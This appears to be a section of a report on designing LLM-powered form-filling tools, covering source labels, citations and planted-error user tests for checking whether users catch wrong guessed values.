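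A builder can run the tool repeatedly with and without the page and count how often each answer appears, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the tool enters "K-5" when it has the page but almost never without it, the value depends on the page. The runs should use the tool's normal prompt at a temperature above 0.

Four reruns give only a rough result. Suppose the tool would guess "K-5" 60% of the time without the page. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, the page then has a 48% chance of seeming to make no difference and an 18% chance of seeming decisive. Otherwise, two of the four answers are "K-5" and the test is inconclusive. More reruns would help, but they take time and money. Jeripity Venkata paid about $95 for 8,970 short requests, or roughly a cent each, and a request with a whole web page would usually cost more. It makes more sense to run these tests before releasing a tool than every time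 someone fills in a form.

Changing the fact is often more informative for the same effort. A tester with 60 pages that state the grades can change the grades on each one, along with any other clues, and see how often the tool enters the new value. If it does so on 59 pages, the true rate is probably between 91% and nearly 100%. If it still enters "K-5" on many of the changed pages, the builder shouldn't tell users that a value came from the page just because the page contains it.

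## Showing users the source, and whether it helps

A *source label* is a mark in the interface that shows the user where a suggestion came from, and it should state only what the tool has checked. If a program has located a phone number on the school's page, "Found in your material" is a fair label. The model may have got the number some other way, but the user mainly needs to know where to look it up. "From general knowledge" is riskier, because a builder usually can't tell whether the model guessed "K-5" from its training or from an earlier form in the prompt. The label "Guess: not in your material" is accurate in both cases.

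### What to label and where to put it

Three labels cover most cases. The table applies them to the American school in Paris, whose page gives neither the country nor the grades.

| Suggestion | Label | What the user sees on opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Found in your material | the whole sentence with the number, and a link to the page |
| Enrollment of 215 | Worked out from your material | the two lines and the sum, 120 + 95 |
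| "France" | Guess | "The page gives the city as Paris but no country" |
| "K-5" | Guess | "No grades found in the text you selected" |

Both guesses get the same label, but the notes let a user accept "France" at a glance and think twice about "K-5".

A builder might prefer to label only the guesses to keep the form tidy. Users may then assume that the tool found any value without a label, much as warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. In the invented example with 96 filled grade boxes, 16 held guesses. If the tool detects and labels 14 of them, the other two look like the 80 copied values. The share of guesses among unlabeled boxes falls from 17% to 2%, but a user who no longer checks those boxes will miss both remaining guesses. If the tool also shows the passage behind each copied value, the user has a chance to notice that one passage is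 about Riverside, the sister school.

"Verified" is a poor label because it doesn't tell the user what was checked. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined how students used AI-written study materials that carried such a label after an expert had checked them. Students relied on the label instead of checking systematically themselves, and they trusted a person they knew from tutorials, not the model. The paper warns that the label can stay in place after the checking has become cursory, for instance when the amount of material grows or a model update changes the output. It recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. A form-filling tool has no tutor checking its output, and a text search that "verifies" a grade span only shows that those characters appear on the page.

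The label can go in the field, appear when the user hovers over the field, or go in a side panel. Everyone sees a label in the field, but it has room for only a word or two. A hover label keeps the form uncluttered, but users have to look for it, and phones have no pointer to hover with. A side panel has room for the passage but takes attention away from the form. A builder can combine these by putting the word "Guess" in the field and the passage one click away. No study in this section compares the same label in different places. In the experiments below, many people never opened a source, which is a reason to put the key word in the field.

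The builder also has to decide whether to prefill a guess or only offer it. A user accepts a prefilled guess by doing nothing, but has to click to accept an offered one. It therefore makes sense to prefill values found in the material and only offer the guesses. But users may click without checking. OmniFill only offered its suggestions, and its users still rarely questioned the guessed grade levels.

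### The OmniFill authors' proposals

OmniFill's users could preview the text they had collected but couldn't read all of it. Aveni and colleagues propose letting people inspect this text from the form and showing them only the part that matches a suggestion. A plain text search would find copied values, and they suggest a smaller language model or a semantic search for reformatted ones. The main model would still make its suggestions from the full context, and a separate system would look for the source afterwards.

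Users often forgot what they had collected, and seeing the matching passage could help them notice a gap. One participant had noticed such a gap, and was the only one to explicitly reject a guessed grade level.

Aveni and colleagues don't specify what the user should see when nothing matches, as with "K-5". A semantic search returns a passage even then, so the tool needs to show clearly when no passage supports the value.

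They also want users to be able to see and edit the saved examples, and suggest that the tool could point out odd ones. In the phone-number task, nine of the 18 participants saved at least one incorrect example, and OmniFill gave them no way to delete it. In two cases, the model later repeated a participant's mistake. GPT-4, a stronger model, made the same two errors when the researchers gave it the same prompts. A user who has accepted a wrong "K-5" would need to find and remove that example, and a "Guess" label saved with the form would make it much easier to find.

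People don't always check the context, even when they can. *VizCopilot* (2025) describes a workplace chatbot that shows users a visual overview of the material it draws on. The overview helped users navigate the material, but they were less likely to check a response when they thought the prompt was simple, and they were often wrong about that. Some also distrusted the AI-written summaries in the overview, and one asked for a pointer to the exact file instead. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) similarly reports that people deliberately skipped checks on simple facts and general knowledge. The grades taught at a school are the kind of fact that seems too simple to check.

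### A college-application assistant that leaves the pasting to the student

*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes EZCollegeApp, a browser extension for high-school students. The student uploads documents such as transcripts, résumés and certificates. When the student clicks on a field in an application form, a small mark appears beside it. Clicking the mark opens a window with a suggestion taken from the documents, or several if, for example, the student has many activities. The student then copies and pastes the text into the form. If the information isn't in the documents, the window shows a notice that it's missing instead of a guess.

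Each answer has numbered citations, and the student can open a panel that shows the cited text with the relevant lines highlighted and a link to the uploaded file. A separate chatbot answers questions about colleges' rules, such as deadlines, and uses colored badges to mark which parts of an answer come from an official website, an FAQ, or a student forum. The badges are useful because a student can't tell from a passage alone how authoritative it is. But the chatbot can also answer general questions from its training without searching, and none of the three badges applies to those answers.

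Liu and colleagues state repeatedly that the extension never changes a form field itself, although one passage describes the answer as "inserted into the form field as a suggestion". The difference matters because pasting by hand is meant to keep the student involved, though a student can still paste a value without checking it. Evaluators took 15 to 20 seconds to review and correct an answer, compared with two to three minutes to write one from scratch, so the tool saves a lot of work on long answers. But typing a short answer such as "K-5" is quicker than opening a window, copying and pasting.

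In a pilot with five students and five counselors, 89% of evaluators reportedly said that the citations increased their trust. The figure may be a share of ratings, since 89% of ten people is not a whole number. The pilot did not measure whether the citations helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

Commercial tools work differently. Liu and colleagues describe Simplify's Copilot, an extension that fills in job applications with one click. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elicit, which extracts details from research papers into a table, shows passages that closely match each answer. The paper contrasts Elicit with Google's and Perplexity's AI search tools, which link to the full original text and leave the reader to find the right part.

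### Links help some people catch errors

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources change which AI answers people accept. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable links, or with both. Each participant saw every version once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

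| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in an earlier trial got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. This makes those answers a reasonable stand-in for an error like "K-5" for a school that teaches K-6.

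Links alone reduced users' agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised their agreement with right answers by 6. The 6-point rise, taken on its own, could be due to chance, but the links clearly affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently. Explanations raised agreement with both, and adding an explanation to the links undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

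The best display depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and at that rate links alone gave the most correct final answers. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a better model, links with an explanation would give more correct final answers than links alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With the explanation, users would catch fewer errors but also reject fewer right answers. Links alone would still be better for a builder who cares more about wrong entries than missing ones.

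Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Even people who opened a link gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links led to whole web pages, where readers had to find the relevant sentence. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They checked sources 30 times and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of those cases.

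Contradictions within an explanation were another useful warning. Theta's incorrect explanation about Brazil gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had such a contradiction, so those questions may have been easier to get right. Still, a form-filling tool that finds both "K-5" and "K-6" in the collected text should show the user both passages instead of choosing one.

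### Links can also raise trust without being opened

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. Average trust was 7.73 with none, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%).

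Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. This may be because they checked answers they already doubted, because checking gave them doubts, or both. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, but 59 of the 101 people given five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 given one.

Some participants received random citations, taken from answers to other people's questions. The paper's results don't establish its abstract's claim that even these increased trust. In the main analysis, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and their being random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of only 0.13. The one direct comparison with uncited answers included only the random citations that people had checked, and showed no significant difference. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of these results look more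 certain than they are.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that bad links can raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search to 4,927 people chosen to represent the US adult population. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether or not the links were valid. The answer was the same with good and bad links, so the extra trust wasn't necessarily misplaced, but people evidently didn't distinguish links that supported the answer from links that were broken or invented.

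Li and Aral also tested marking parts of an answer by how confident the AI was in them, with orange for low confidence and green for high. This made people trust the answer less. Li and Aral conclude that the effect holds for both high and low confidence, but participants saw either orange alone or orange and green together, so green alone might have had a different effect. If a form marks confidence, this is a reason to test the marks on right values as well as wrong ones, since users may become warier of both.

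These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because a link can help readers find an error but can also give them a reason to believe the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta was wrong, links alone made people less likely to agree with it, but their average confidence in their final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said that links made an answer seem more credible.

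Whether a source link helps users of a form-filling tool depends largely on what they find when they follow it. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant web pages that generally contained the right answer. But if the tool guesses "K-5" and links to a page that doesn't list the school's grades, most users will take the link as a sign that the guess is credible without opening it, and the few who open it will find nothing that contradicts the guess.

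A model that adds its own citations could easily create this situation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* found that a small Llama model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same names. A page about the right school would meet that condition even if it didn't list the grades. The tool should therefore attach a passage to a value only after a separate check, and otherwise tell the user it found nothing. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants said they had given a different answer from Theta's when it offered no sources, so an explicit message may well make some people reconsider.

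### Showing the passage instead of a link

The study by Irons and colleagues is the closest to form filling. Participants reviewed tables that an AI had filled in from three news articles about threatened animals. The tables had five fields, including the location of the study, the technology used and the main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. To create these errors, the researchers asked the model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the right ones in format and detail. One entry gave the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada.

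Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraph group worked faster than the article group and judged the answers about as accurately. The explanation group was also fast, but accepted more of the wrong answers. For complex answers, the full article may still be better.

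The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so most explanations supported the answer, although some described it as wrong. An explanation that weighed the evidence on both sides might do less harm. But a tool that prompts its model to explain a suggestion the model has just made is likely to get a one-sided explanation.

The good result for passages may not extend to guesses. Irons and colleagues used only fields whose answers were in all three articles, so the text contradicted every wrong entry. A reader who sees a paragraph about Scotland can tell that "Alberta" is wrong. For a "K-5" guess, the three closest paragraphs would contain no grades, and the reader would have to notice that they were missing. The participants also only had to check answers, whereas people filling in a form are mainly trying to finish it.

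In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people compared ordinary search results with short passages chosen to account for an extracted answer. They felt that the chosen passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, much more often than the search results. One complained that a search result didn't explain why the model had given its answer. These opinions about the display don't measure how many errors people caught, but they support showing the one sentence that contains the value, with a little context, rather than several loosely related paragraphs.

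More detail can also make people warier without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on missions to Mars. For one draft, they could click on a sentence to see its source. For the other, the interface split the AI's answers to their questions into claims, matched these to claims in the source papers, and showed which had no support and what the answers had left out.

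Average trust in the model, on a seven-point scale, was 4.22 with the simple display and 3.68 with the detailed one. But people edited the drafts about equally, averaging 0.73 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means they changed nothing. They also found the detailed display harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust isn't enough to change behavior when people are short of time and the task is demanding.

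The study measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they corrected. Someone who fixed the only false claim in a draft by replacing one number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. So the detailed display might have helped people catch errors without the word counts showing it. Error correction is easier to measure in a form, because the tester knows which value is wrong and can see whether the user saved it.

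### A test with planted errors

The most useful test for a builder is to give people a wrong but typical value and see whether a label stops them from saving it. For the school form, the steps are:

1. Choose a school that teaches K-6. Collect text from its website that doesn't mention the grades, and make sure that another page does, so that a careful user could find them. Set the tool to suggest "K-5".
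2. Choose a second school with the same gap that really does teach K-5. The same suggestion is now right.
3. Add several ordinary schools whose pages state everything, and let the tool copy the values correctly.
4. Randomly give each participant a version of the form with labels or one without. Keep everything else the same, but vary the order of the schools.
5. Compare the values that people save, not the ones they first accept and may still edit.

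Each participant should get only one planted error. Someone who has caught one will probably look harder for the next, which would make the label's effect harder to measure. Irons and colleagues got more data from each person by making 30% of the answers wrong, but people may be more alert with a tool that is wrong that often than with one that seldom makes mistakes.

Both groups also need to see the same error about the same school. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compares a detailed display, such as "5/5 Claims Verified", with a simpler label and with no label, using texts about silk, matcha and quantum physics. The only false text shown with the detailed display is about matcha, and the only false text shown with the simpler label is about quantum physics. If readers spot more errors with one than the other, the reason could be the topic.

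Participants should be free not to check anything. *U-Lens* (2026), which tests a display of uncertainty in long answers, requires people to use five "verification credits" before they can finish. That is a good way to learn where people look when they have to check, but a label on a form is useful only if it leads people to check voluntarily.

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the builder hopes to detect. Let *p*₁ be the share of people who save the wrong value without labels, and *p*₂ the share who do so with labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

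*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If labels reduce wrong acceptances from 90% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.09 ≈ 28.8, or 29 people per group. It slightly underestimates the number needed for groups this small. A builder using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would need about 38 per group.

A fall of 30 percentage points would be a very large effect. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow as the fall gets smaller. Its last row uses the fall that Kim and colleagues found when they added links to a wrong answer.

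| Wrong acceptances without labels | With labels | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 |
| 78.2% | 68.2% | 305 |

A test with 29 people per group can therefore detect a large benefit from a label but may miss a modest one. Even if the test finds a benefit, its estimate of the size will be imprecise. If 26 of 29 people saved the wrong value without labels and 17 of 29 did with them, the observed fall would be 31 percentage points, but the true fall could plausibly be between 8 and 50.

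The result when "K-5" is correct is just as important, because a label that makes people reject every guess is no better than leaving the box blank. If 27 of 29 people in each group saved the correct value, the labels could still have lowered acceptance by as much as 16 percentage points, because the groups are so small. The builder can get a better estimate by showing each person several correct guesses, as long as the analysis accounts for how one person's choices tend to be alike.

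The builder can put the results into the earlier comparison between a guess and a blank. When a guess was 95% likely to be right and users caught a tenth of the errors, the guess saved an average of 19 seconds but lost an average of 27. If labels raise the share of errors caught to 40%, the loss falls to about 18 seconds, and the guess becomes just worth offering. But if the labels also make users reject one right guess in twenty, the saving falls to about 18 seconds too, and the guess no longer has an advantage. Time spent reading the labels would then make the blank the better choice.

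This test assumes the tool labels the guess correctly. Some guesses will get past its checks, so a second test should label the planted "K-5" as "Found in your material" and show the sentence about Riverside as its source. If people save the wrong value more often than they do with no label, the builder has to weigh that harm against the benefit of correct labels, based on how often the tool makes each kind of mistake. Both tests are worth repeating with people who have used the tool for several weeks, since users may stop reading a label they see on every form.
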